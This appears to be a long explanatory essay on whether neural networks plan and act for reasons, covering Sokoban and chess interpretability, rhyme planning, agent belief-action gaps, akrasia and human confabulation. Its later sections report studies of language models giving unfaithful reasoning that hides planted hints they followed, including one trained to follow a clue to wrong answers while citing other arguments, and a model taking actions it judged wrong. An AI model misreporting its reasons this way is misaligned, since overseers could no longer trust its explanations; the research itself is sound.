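Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve. Researchers have studied a network that learned the game by model-free reinforcement learning and carries an internal state from one move to the next. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* examined a network of the same design.

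*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) defines a plan as a sequence of future actions. A network causally represents its plan if a simple probe can predict those actions from the network's internal state and if editing that state changes the actions to match the edit. Search also requires the network to generate several full or partial plans, evaluate them and pick the best.

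Their probe predicted at least 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance. When they edited the internal state to send a box in a different direction, the box went that way 49.3% of the time. Many of the failures involved pushes that would have left a box stuck. The figure rose to 82.5% when they counted an edit as successful if it could produce any alternative push that didn't leave a box stuck. The network evidently has a plan that guides its actions, and the plan is sensitive to at least some bad consequences. But they found no representation of how good each plan was, and concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search.

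Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, looked at the weights and found a more detailed mechanism. The network's internal state consists of channels, each holding one number for every square of the warehouse. A high number in a "push right" channel means that the agent will push a box on that square to the right. Taufeeque and colleagues call these path channels, and researchers can read the plan from them without training a probe.

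For example, a box might start on the first square of a six-square corridor, with a target on the sixth. The box has to be pushed right from square 1 to start and from square 5 to reach the target, so the network marks "push right" on those two squares. Small sets of weights called kernels, which apply the same calculation at every square, then extend the plan forwards from 1 to 2 and backwards from 5 to 4. Marking square 3 completes the path. In the real network these steps overlap, and other kernels handle turns.

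If a path runs into a wall, the network puts negative numbers there, and the same kernels spread them back along the path, erasing it and leaving room for another route. When two routes require different pushes from the same square, the channels suppress each other until the stronger one dominates.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the channels by erasing what they had stored from the previous step. Erasing all 59 path channels caused a 57.6% drop in the rate of solved levels, while erasing the other 37 channels caused a 10.5% drop. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still caused a 41.3% drop, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference. They also built a level with two equally good routes and removed the kernels that made "down" and "right" compete. Both routes then stayed active, so the network normally holds two alternatives and settles on one.

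This is better evidence of planning than the chess studies provide. It explains how the plan forms as well as where it is, and the ablations used a standard set of medium-difficulty levels rather than positions picked because they seemed to need look-ahead. The same structures appeared in four other separately trained networks. Strengthening the kernels let the network solve a level of 40 × 40 squares, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 levels. The main limitation is that Sokoban is a small world in which a plan can be laid out directly on the map.

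### Rhymes chosen in advance

Language models write one token at a time, but a poet who needs a rhyme has to think about the end of the line before reaching it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The researchers broke the model's activations down into features, patterns that each tend to represent one concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they introduced a feature for "green", it wrote a different line that led up to that word. These interventions provide causal evidence, but they don't show how the model chose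 between the two candidate words. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that such explanations hold only for the prompt studied, whereas an analysis of a network's weights applies to every input.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for latent planning. An internal representation of a word must cause the model to produce that word later (forward planning), and the same representation must cause the model to write something that prepares for the word (backward planning). Predicting a future word from the model's activations is therefore not enough to show planning. A probe might predict "Austin" when a model has just read "The capital of Texas", but the model would write "is" next whether or not it already represented "Austin".

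A simple test of both conditions is to have a model complete "Someone who handles financial records is". To write "an" correctly, the model must already have selected "accountant". Alibaba's open Qwen-3 language models get better at this as they get larger. The smallest versions always wrote "a", while the version with 14 billion parameters wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it.

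Hanna and Ameisen found features that represent the coming noun. Removing them made "an" less likely, and amplifying them corrected many failures to write "an". Neither change had much effect when the right article was "a". The model seems to write "a" by default, and its plan seems to matter mainly when the default would be wrong, so a heuristic and a plan contribute to the same choice.

In couplets, the same models planned much less. Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 first lines and altered the models' features for the rhyming sound. The largest model they altered switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. They then took the second lines written with and without this change, removed the last word from each, and steered the model towards the new rhyme. It found a suitable word equally often in both cases, so the lines written with the change had done little to prepare for the new rhyme.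 The models planned the rhyme ahead but, with a few exceptions such as stock phrases like "in the night", did not build the line towards it.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared 14 open models from three families. In the larger models, a probe at the line break in a couplet could predict the rhyming word the model would write about eight tokens later. To test whether the models used this information, Ma and Rui replaced the activations at the line break, or at the last word of the first line, with those from a couplet that had a different rhyme. The table shows how often the second line switched to that rhyme when they replaced the activations at every layer.

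| Model | Activations replaced at the last word | Activations replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the information at the line break. Ma and Rui traced most of the effect to five attention heads, which copy the rhyme from the last word to the line break. The other models can refer back to the last word whenever they need it, so they don't have to choose a rhyme in advance. In those models, the rhyme is easy to read at the line break but has no effect on the output from there, like the count in Huang and Chang's small vision network.

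The causal result rests on only five pairs of prompts, with 20 samples each. It concerns the sound of the rhyme, not whether the preceding words prepare for it. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama model showed no such effect. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) adds correlational evidence from other Llama and Qwen models. Activations in these models predicted later tokens, but much more weakly as the distance grew.

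These open models are small compared with the leading current systems, which may plan quite differently internally. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary text training does little to encourage planning, because the next word always comes from the text, even if the model's own choice would have led to a dead end. A model trained by reinforcement on its own output must continue from the words it has already chosen. Models trained to carry out long tasks might therefore plan more, but neither study tested this.

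### The map and route of a language-model agent

The grid-world agent, GPT-OSS-20B, provides a test outside poetry. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes a probe trained to identify what was on each square from the agent's activations. The probe was right about 70% of the time, and 75.7% of the time on 11 × 11 grids, where a simpler linear probe was right only 39.1% of the time. On average, the decoded positions of the agent and the goal were within two squares of the true ones, but the walls were much less clear.

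The decoded map helps explain some of the agent's mistakes. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded one. In these cases, the agent may have been heading sensibly for where it thought the goal was. Some of these moves must be right on the decoded grid only by chance, though, because shifting the goal by a square or two often makes a different move correct.

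The researchers also trained a decoder to read the agent's next ten moves all at once, so that it could not use its prediction of one move to predict the next. The decoder got the first move right 41.5% of the time before the agent had written its chain of thought and 66.5% of the time afterwards. It got all of the first five moves right in at most 7.3% of cases.

Random guessing among four directions would get five moves in a row right only 0.1% of the time, but that is a weak baseline. A decoder that could detect only that the goal lay up and to the right could choose randomly between those two moves at each step. If the route used only those moves, it would get all five right about 3% of the time. The activations therefore hold some information about the route, but it may be little more than the general direction of the goal.

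This evidence is almost entirely correlational. The researchers copied activations from a second grid in which they had moved the agent or the goal. This changed the agent's choices only when they replaced every layer at once, either at the tokens that spelled out the grid or just before the action. Replacing a single layer at the positions they had probed had no effect. They did not test whether the agent compares routes. They did generate the grids at random, so the results don't depend on choosing cases that the agent solved.

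### Whether a plan gives the agent a reason

An agent that follows a stored sequence of actions is not necessarily acting on a reason, because it may carry out the sequence even when doing so no longer serves a purpose. A plan is evidence that the agent acts for the sake of an outcome only if the plan represents that outcome and the outcome's value affects whether the agent follows the plan.

The Sokoban network comes closest to meeting both conditions. Its plans start partly from the targets, and it abandons routes that can't reach them. Taufeeque and colleagues think the numbers in the path channels also resemble stored values, because targets raise them and obstacles lower them. They conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser, with a learned objective that differs slightly from its reward.

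A network that plans can still have particular preferences that work like heuristics. In training, the network lost 0.1 points for every step, so shorter solutions were better, but the numbers in the path channels don't fall as a path gets longer. The network usually takes the shorter route because its two ends meet first. The researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes. A route's shortness is a reason to take it and causes the network to do so, but the network doesn't appear to represent shortness as an advantage.

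The network also sometimes walks in a circle at the start of a level, which loses it points and moves no boxes. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues showed that circling gives it time to improve its plan. When they made it wait six steps before acting, about three-quarters of the early circling disappeared. Training probably reinforced circling because it is useful, but there is no evidence that the network represents the benefit of extra time, so the circling may be a habit that happens to help planning.

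These experiments also don't establish that the value of the final outcome matters. Leela's look-ahead follows lines that end in checkmate, and its weights fix how good checkmate is. If a new rule made checkmate lose the game, the network would presumably keep looking for checkmates, because none of its inputs could represent the rule. A fixed aim doesn't rule out acting for reasons, since a person who always wants to stay alive can still choose sensible ways to do so. But because Leela's aim is fixed, an experimenter can't test the role of value by changing the input.

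Researchers could instead change the value inside the network. In Sokoban, they could try to alter whatever makes a target worth reaching while leaving the network's information about its position intact. If the network stopped planning routes to that target but still planned routes to the others, its plans would depend on the target's value. The experiment is simpler with a language model, because researchers can ask for a second line that must not rhyme. If "rabbit" is active at the line break only when they ask for a rhyme, the model is planning the word in order to rhyme. If it is active either way, the first line may simply trigger the word.

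A plan that passes such tests may still have a poor aim. A good decoder might have detected the grid agent's detours to the useless key before they happened, and the plan it found would have been real but aimed at a mere cue. Conversely, a network made only of heuristics could in principle respond to reasons without comparing alternatives, as the braking driver does, provided its heuristics detect the features that matter.

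## Solutions that a network computes but does not act on

A network can represent reasons for one action and still take another. Similarly, a person may be convinced that she should put her phone down and sleep, yet keep scrolling. Philosophers call this weakness of will, or akrasia.

### Acting against one's own judgement

Davidson gave the standard modern account in a 1970 essay, "How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?". An agent shows weakness of will in doing *x* if three conditions hold:

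1. The agent does *x* intentionally.
2. The agent believes that another action, *y*, is open to them.
3. The agent judges that, all things considered, it would be better to do *y*.

Acting against one's better judgement looks impossible if people always want most what they judge best and always do what they want most. Davidson's solution is that the weak-willed agent judges *y* better in light of all the reasons considered, but also judges *x* simply better, and does *x*. The agent never concludes from the first judgement that *y* is simply better, much as a person can admit that all the evidence points to rain and still not expect any. That is irrational, but the two judgements do not contradict each other.

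A person can act against their better judgement out of a sense of duty as well as temptation. In one of Davidson's examples, a tired man in bed remembers that he has not brushed his teeth. He decides that on balance it would be better to stay where he is, but he gets up because he feels too strongly that he ought to follow the generally sensible rule of brushing them.

When people act against their own judgement, the action sometimes fits their reasons better than the judgement does. In "On Acting Rationally against One's Best Judgment" (2000), Nomy Arpaly describes Emily, who has always believed that she should take a doctorate in chemistry. During the programme she grows restless and sad. The causes are good reasons to leave, such as work that makes little use of her talents, but she ignores them when she deliberates. One day she quits on impulse and calls herself irrational. Arpaly argues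 that Emily is more rational in leaving than she would have been in staying, because her feelings responded to the reasons she had ignored. Arpaly later made a similar point about Huckleberry Finn, who believes he ought to turn in Jim, an escaped slave, but finds that he can't.

### Chess solutions that disappear in the last layers

The Leela Chess Zero network in which Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead sometimes computes a winning move but plays a different one. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2026) studies these cases with a method called the logit lens. Normally, only the last layer's activations go to the part of the network that turns them into move probabilities. The logit lens sends an earlier layer's activations there instead, which shows the move the network would play if it stopped at that layer. Unlike a probe, the lens has no trained parts,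 so it cannot learn to solve the puzzles by itself.

The moves read out from the network's layers make sense as chess. When Sandmann and colleagues had the layers play one another, the estimated rating rose from 351 for the input to 1,670 for the penultimate layer and 2,268 for the full network.

In one puzzle, Black can sacrifice the queen and give checkmate on the next move. The sacrifice has the highest probability of any move from layer 8 to the penultimate layer, where it reaches 57%. In the final output it falls to 36.0%, just below the 36.1% for a quiet pawn move that leaves Black losing.

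Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle "forgotten" if the network ranks the correct first move highest at some intermediate layer but not in its output. Using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones. They kept a forgotten puzzle only if the network could finish the win after the first move, meaning that it gave each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% after the earlier moves were played. The filters select difficult positions, so these counts don't measure how often the network forgets a good move in ordinary games.

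In 87.3% of the chess puzzles whose solution the network computes but does not play, the solution involves a sacrifice. In 68.3% of these puzzles, the network plays a quiet move instead. Nearly half of the solutions end in checkmate.

### Evidence that look-ahead still runs

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles to test whether look-ahead fails in these positions and an intermediate layer finds the right move by luck. As before, patching the square where the third move would land had an unusually large effect on the correct move's log odds. A probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. By the team's criterion, look-ahead was present in 85.9% of the forgotten puzzles suitable for patching.

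Look-ahead could be present without having produced the intermediate solution, since a layer might rank the correct move first merely because it gives check. To test this, Sandmann and colleagues took 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the correct move still ranked first at the penultimate layer. They cut the one connection that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. The correct move then lost first place in 29.9% of the puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they instead cut all the other connections in the same attention head. Also cutting the matching connection in a second head raised the figure from 29.9% to 44.4%. Because the information can travel by other routes, these are minimum estimates of how often the solution depended on look-ahead. For more than half of the puzzles, nobody has shown that it did.

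Leela has a second output, the value head, which estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, it gave a higher chance of winning to the position after the correct move than to the position after the network's own choice. Both of those positions come one move after the puzzle position, and once the correct move has been played, the sacrifice has already happened and the win is easier to find. For the puzzle position itself, the value head gave an average winning chance of only 21.6%, compared with 63.0% for solved puzzles. The two outputs therefore did not disagree about the puzzle position.

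### The shift to safe play

To find out what displaces the solutions, Sandmann and colleagues measured the kinds of move that each layer favours. They used scoring rules from an older version of Stockfish, another chess engine, for properties such as the safety of a king or the threats a player is making. A layer's preference for a property *c* is the average change in *c* that its moves would bring about:

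Δc*ₗ* = Σ*ₘ* π*ₗ*(*m*) Δc*ₘ*

A layer's preference for a property is Σ*ₘ* π*ₗ*(*m*)Δc*ₘ*, where π*ₗ*(*m*) is the probability that layer *l* gives to move *m*, and Δc*ₘ* is how much that move changes the property. If a layer gives 0.7 to a move that improves king safety by 20 points and 0.3 to a move that reduces it by 30, its preference for king safety is 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 30 = 5. Across 10,000 positions from computer games, early and middle layers favoured attacking moves. Late layers shifted towards moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

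Sandmann and colleagues then steered the network against this shift. Using ordinary game positions, they found the direction in the activations that made the network give more weight to the opponent's threats, and they pushed the penultimate layer's activations the opposite way. The network then played 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles correctly, none of which had been used to choose the setting. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it gained 519 solutions and lost 129. Steering in random directions helped much less.

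This is good causal evidence that the preference for safety contributes to the forgetting. It is weaker evidence that steering only recovers solutions already present, because the same steering also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. Some of the 71.7% may therefore come from a general shift towards attacking moves, which chess puzzles tend to reward. Sandmann and colleagues checked whether the safety measures merely pick out captures, checks and sacrifices. This explained part of the effect, but three of the four measures worked better than this explanation would predict. How the network implements the preference is still unknown.

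### Caution as a compressed response to reasons

The preference for safety may itself be a response to reasons. Giving up a queen usually loses the game, and there is good reason not to ignore an opponent's threats. A network that prefers safe moves has learned something true about most positions, much as a heuristic can work well in the environment it fits.

Leela's network is trained to match the results of a search through possible continuations, and that search did not favor caution in the forgotten puzzles. When Sandmann and colleagues ran it on them, it gave the correct move 93.1% of the weight on average. They think such positions most likely never came up in training. If so, the network learned a preference for caution that suited its training positions and applied it to some positions it had not seen.

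The last layer does more good than harm overall. Taking the move from the penultimate layer instead would give the correct move in 43.7% of the forgotten puzzles but only 76.7% of the solved ones, for a total of about 21,900 correct first moves, compared with 23,601 for the full network. These figures don't measure the value of caution alone, because the last layer does other things besides favouring safety. But the 129 puzzles lost to steering suggest that caution sometimes supports the right move. In such positions the late layers resemble Emily's restlessness, which reflected something her deliberation had missed.

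In a forced checkmate, however, the opponent never gets a free turn to carry out a threat, so the threats are no longer a reason against the sacrifice. The late layers still lower its probability. They don't always lower it enough to prevent a sacrifice, since 26% of the solved puzzles in the general set also involve one. An experimenter could measure how much the reduction depends on whether the threats matter by comparing pairs of positions with the same threats, where only one position has a forced win that makes them harmless. If the late layers lowered the sacrifice's probability equally in both, they would be responding to the threats as a cue rather than as a reason.

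### The belief-action gap in a grid world

Language models allow another kind of evidence, because researchers can ask them about their situation as well as probe their activations. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B cross a 9 × 9 grid where it needed a key to open a door on the way to a goal. They analysed 3,194 decisions from 200 runs.

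To estimate the agent's beliefs, Okcu and colleagues trained probes to read its position, whether it held the key and whether the door was open. The probes gave a probability to every possible state of the grid. In separate runs, they asked the model direct questions, such as whether the square to its left was a wall.

To estimate what the agent valued, they used inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from choices to the values that would best explain them. It assigns a value *g* to each state and assumes that the agent tends to move to states with higher values:

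P(*a* | *s*) = exp(*g*(*s′ₐ*)) / Σ*ᵦ* exp(*g*(*s′ᵦ*))

Here *s′ₐ* is the state that action *a* leads to, and the sum covers all four moves. The belief-action gap is the value the agent loses by not choosing the best move given its estimated beliefs:

R = max*ᵦ* E[*g*(*s′ᵦ*)] − E[*g*(*s′ₐ*)]

In this formula, *a* is the move the agent made, and the averages are over the states that are possible according to the probes. In an invented example from the paper, the agent moves right, which has an expected value of 2.47, when moving up has an expected value of 3.95, so the gap is 1.48. If the agent knew exactly where it was, its expected value would be 5.34, but the extra 1.39 is due to the agent's uncertainty about its position and does not count towards the gap.

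When the model had to move without reasoning first, the probes read the key and the door perfectly in states outside their training data, and placed the agent within one square of its true position 95.5% of the time. After the model had reasoned, accuracy fell to 89.5% for the key, 88.6% for the door and 60.8% for the position. Yet the agent's moves fitted its estimated beliefs better, with the average gap across all decisions shrinking from 0.467 to 0.268. Sharper information about the grid therefore does not seem to explain the improvement.

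Three other results compare what the agent had available with what it did:

- In three decisions where the agent walked into a wall, the model correctly answered that the way was blocked.
- In a separate experiment on a grid with four rooms, a value model fitted to the best moves predicted them with 96.0% accuracy from the agent's activations. The same kind of model fitted to the agent's own moves reached only 45.4%.
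- While the model reasoned, its preferred move changed from a best move to a worse one 161 times. In 66 of these changes, its answers to all six questions about its current state stayed correct.

Okcu and colleagues caution that their measurements do not identify the cause of any failure, and that "belief" and "value" are only names for what they measured. The three wall cases are illustrations. A separate question may also draw out information that the network did not use in its original decision. The 96.0% figure shows that the activations contain enough information to work out the best move, but the fitted model may have done some of that computation itself.

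The value estimates are a more serious weakness. They predicted only 29.2% of the agent's moves before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers inferred the values from the agent's choices, so a badly fitting value model would produce an apparent gap between values and actions even if the agent always did what it valued most.

The causal tests also leave the role of the probed information unclear. When Okcu and colleagues added a direction associated with a particular move to the activations near the end of the reasoning, the agent switched to that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than with a random direction. By contrast, a sentence in the reasoning that recommended the second-choice move changed the preferred move in 62.5% of cases even when the model was already at least 95% settled on another.

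### Whether this is weakness of will

Davidson's conditions require a single agent that both makes a judgement and acts against it. It is hard to identify such a judgement in Leela. The logit lens shows what the network would play if its later layers added nothing, and in many positions that is a bad move. In one solved puzzle, the middle layers rank first a queen check that loses the queen, and the final output correctly rejects it. The check is not plausibly Leela's considered judgement, so ranking first in a middle layer is not enough to make a move one. The value head's output is closer to an overall judgement, but it did not rate as wins the positions where an earlier layer favoured the solution and the final output did not.

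Leela is better described as having two learned components that compete. One follows forced lines of play, the other favours safe moves, and the output depends on their relative strength. Neither is the network's all-things-considered judgement about what is best. Adding the search program doesn't produce weakness of will either, because the whole engine usually finds the solution and plays it. With a budget of 2,048 positions, it made the correct first move in 99.1% of the forgotten puzzles.

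Competition inside a system does not rule out weakness of will, since human brains also contain competing processes. One of those processes plausibly counts as a person's judgement because of its wider role. For example, someone who judges that she ought to sleep can say so, plan around it, and reproach herself for staying up. Leela's intermediate solution has no such role, but a conclusion that a language model writes down could play part of it.

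*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) studies the "knowing-doing gap", in which a model has the relevant knowledge but fails to act on it. The model repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. Before each choice, it calculates a score for every option, which combines the average payoff so far with a bonus for options it has seldom tried. The researchers check whether the calculation is correct and whether the model picks the top-scoring option. A model that calculates correctly and then picks another option has departed from its own working, but it may have followed the procedure without concluding that the top-scoring option was the best choice.

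*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) comes closer to Davidson's case by having the same model judge an action and then decide whether to take it. It reports that, on a selected set of scenarios, OLMo-3, an open language model, took the action it had judged wrong about 19% of the time. That was 10 percentage points more than in matching scenarios without the pressure to do wrong, though the uncertainty range in the main analysis reached down to zero. The model also had time to deliberate before judging but had to act at once, and even with nothing at stake, its immediate choices favoured the wrong action more than its judgements did. Unequal time to deliberate may therefore explain part of the gap between its judgements and its actions, and a fairer test would allow the same amount of reasoning for both.

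A test also has to distinguish an agent that acts against its judgement from one that lacks the information to form that judgement. *STOCKTAKE* (2026) points out that many evaluations compare an agent with an ideal policy that has information the agent never saw. The agent's shortfall then combines what it did not know with what it knew but did not use. *STOCKTAKE* instead compares the agent with a reference policy that has the same information.

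Even if the information is in the network, the part that chooses the action may not use it. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) considers this objection and replies that failing to use accurate, accessible information is a belief-action gap, whatever the mechanism. That definition is reasonable for building better agents, but it covers more than weakness of will. For example, a person who knows that a shop shuts early on Sundays, but sets off late because she didn't remember in time, hasn't acted against her judgement.

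### Influence and control

Leela's forgotten puzzles show a weakness in the usual evidence that a computation matters, because a computation can change the probabilities of moves without determining which move the network plays. In one mate-in-two puzzle, cutting the look-ahead connection lowers the correct move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. This fall of 1.79 in log odds would count as a large causal effect in the earlier look-ahead experiments, but the network plays the wrong move with or without the connection.

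Finding a computation that tracks reasons therefore doesn't show that it determines what the network does, even if removing it changes the probabilities of different actions. Researchers also need to know whether changing the computation changes the chosen action when something else in the network favours a different one. They can't test this in positions where look-ahead and caution favour the same move, just as they could learn little about a shopkeeper's motives from his fair prices while fairness is profitable.

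It is also unsafe to infer from a wrong move that the network never found the right one. A purely behavioural test would count every forgotten puzzle as a failure to find the winning move, but in many of them the network had found it and look-ahead was still running.

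## Whether a model's stated reasons are the ones that moved it

Unlike the chess engine Leela, which can't be asked why it passed over a winning sacrifice, a language model will readily explain its choices. Many language models also write out reasons before they act. Anscombe tied acting for a reason to being able to answer the question "Why?", but an answer can be sincere and still name the wrong reason. Psychologists studied such answers in people for decades before machines could give them.

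### Shoppers, detergents and swinging cords

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a survey in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and then explained their choice. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether position might have had an effect, nearly everyone denied it.

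In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later named things of various kinds. Those who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across eight such pairs, memorising the words raised the frequency of the expected answer from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the pairs but gave other reasons for their answers, such as that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it.

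When asked directly, about a third of the students agreed that the word pairs had probably influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson compared the number who said this with the number actually influenced, which they estimated using students who had not learned the relevant pair. Across the eight answers, the first number ranged from 0 to 244% of the second, so for some answers nobody reported a real influence, and for others more than twice as many people reported one as had been influenced.

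They also retell an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other. When they were stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging. Most soon tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum, but fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even after persistent questioning. Some people had first seen him twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had found to be no help. All of them credited the twirling weight and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

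Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people asked about the causes of their behaviour often judge which causes are plausible instead of observing what happened. Such a report is true whenever the plausible cause is also the real one, so a correct answer doesn't show that someone has looked inward. Nisbett and Wilson picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, which limits how far the results generalise, but they were no better at predicting what would influence people than the people were at reporting it.

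### Reasons for a choice nobody made

Psychologists call a sincere but made-up explanation a confabulation. Choice-blindness experiments test individuals for it by asking them to explain a choice they didn't make. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked why the participant had chosen it.

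Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Counting everything they said afterwards raised the figure to 26% at most. Some explanations mentioned a feature that only the wrong face had, so they cannot have described the original choice. Others fitted only the face the person had picked, such as a remark about a smile when the photograph in their hand showed a solemn woman. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found them no different from the rest in emotion, detail or certainty. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) likewise reports very few differences in the words people used.

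People may notice more than they let on. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on a computer with colour photographs of various subjects, swapping eight choices for each of 41 participants. The participants reported 56% of the swaps at the time. When told about the trick afterwards and asked which trials it had affected, they identified 84%. Their pupils also widened more at swapped pictures than at the ones they had chosen, even when they didn't report the swap.

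Many of those who had kept quiet thought they had pressed the wrong key, or that the swaps were part of the experiment. Ten participants never reported a swap, and eight of them said they had simply given reasons for the picture in front of them. The evidence is weaker for faces, because a second group of 23 people could identify only 43% of the swaps afterwards. It also can't establish that participants in the original experiment noticed the swaps, because those were made with a skilful card trick. But it does suggest that someone may also give a false reason without believing it, because the situation calls for a reason. A language model that has to justify an answer might do the same.

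### What the experiments leave standing

The shoppers were wrong about what caused their choice, but perhaps not about their reasons. *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons* (Sandis, 2015) argues that a shopper may have chosen the right-hand pair because it seemed smoother, while its position explains why it seemed smoother. In the terms used earlier, the position is an explanatory reason and the supposed smoothness is her motivating reason. She can be wrong that the stockings were smoother and still be right that she chose them for that reason. Sandis adds that "the reason for her choice" can mean either kind of reason. Mad cow disease, for example, can be the reason for a cow's death without being a reason the cow had for dying.

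*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself, which people can introspect. On the other side, *Confabulation and rational obligations for self knowledge* points out that the pairs were identical, and infers that people generally did not base their preference on any reason they perceived. The experiment can't show which reading is right. For Sandis to be right, people must have had the impression of smoothness before they chose, but they may have chosen first and thought of smoothness only when asked.

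Even if Sandis is right, an honest report of a motivating reason may be of little help in predicting what the agent will do next. He imagines a Professor Moody who sincerely grades essays on merit, although his mood determines how much merit he sees in them. Moody can accurately say that he gave a low mark because the essay seemed pedestrian, but anyone who wants to predict his marks would do better to ask about his mood.

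People can also report a good deal about how they make choices accurately. Morris, Carlson and colleagues, in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between rental homes, or between films, that differed in nine attributes, and then say how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers also estimated the weights from the choices themselves. The average correlation between the reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. About half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but without them the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82.

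Morris and colleagues tested whether people were merely inferring the weights from their own behaviour by showing each person's choices to an observer, who was paid for accuracy. The observers' correlations were 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for films, so the choosers probably had information that their choices did not reveal. Participants knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they chose, and the attributes were listed in front of them. A shopper has no such list, and if she made one, she would be very unlikely to include whether an item was on the right.

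### The hint test

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it names what produced the output. Researchers usually can't list everything that produced a language model's answer, so they add one influence themselves. They ask a multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint and once with one, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably made the difference. The explanation is unfaithful on this point if it argues for C without mentioning the hint.

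An early version of this test, by Miles Turpin and colleagues in 2023, closely resembled the stocking experiment. They reordered the answer options in the worked examples before a question so that the correct one was always A. Models of the time often switched to A on the new question, and they justified it on other grounds, almost never mentioning the pattern.

Those models wrote a few sentences of reasoning because the prompt told them to. Later models learned through reward training to reason at length before answering. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether this made the models more likely to disclose what had influenced their answers. They used six kinds of hint and counted only the questions on which the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

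A model sometimes changes its answer for no particular reason, so some switches to the hinted option have nothing to do with the hint. Chen and colleagues estimated the share of switches that the hint caused as

α = 1 − *q* / ((*n* − 2)*p*)

where *n* is the number of options, *p* is how often the model moves to the hinted option, and *q* is how often it moves to some other option that is neither hinted nor its original answer. Suppose there are four options, *p* is 0.40 and *q* is 0.10. Chance moves then reach each of the two remaining options 5% of the time, so about 5 of the 40 points would have gone to the hinted option anyway, and α is 0.875. If the model mentions the hint in 35% of its switches, the corrected rate is 0.35 / 0.875 = 40%.

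In another experiment, they trained a model in environments that rewarded following a planted clue to a wrong answer. The model learned to follow the clue on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six environments it mentioned the clue less than 2% of the time and gave other arguments for the answer. Training had taught the model to respond to a cue while producing text that made it look as if it were responding to reasons.

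How often models mention the hints they follow depends heavily on the kind of hint and the kind of model. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier study in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than comparable models without reasoning training, but that study used only hints that appealed to a user's opinion, on a single set of questions. A low rate of mention can also be interpreted in more than one way. A professor's opinion is some evidence about the answer, so a model that follows it may be responding to a reason that it leaves out. The omission makes the explanation incomplete, but doesn't show that none of the stated reasons affected the answer.

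Unfaithful explanations also occur without planted hints. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of questions, such as whether one place lies south of another and, separately, whether the second lies south of the first. Some models answered yes to both, or no to both, and supported each answer with plausible facts. GPT-4o mini did this systematically on 13% of the pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning at length, on 0.04%. A leaning towards "yes" would explain such contradictory answers better than the facts the model cites.

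### How Claude adds and how it says it adds

Researchers can use hints to find what a model's explanation leaves out, but to compare the explanation with the computation behind it, they have to trace the computation. Lindsey and colleagues did this for addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model used one path to estimate a total in the low nineties and another to find the last digit, 5, but in its explanation it wrote that it had carried the 1.

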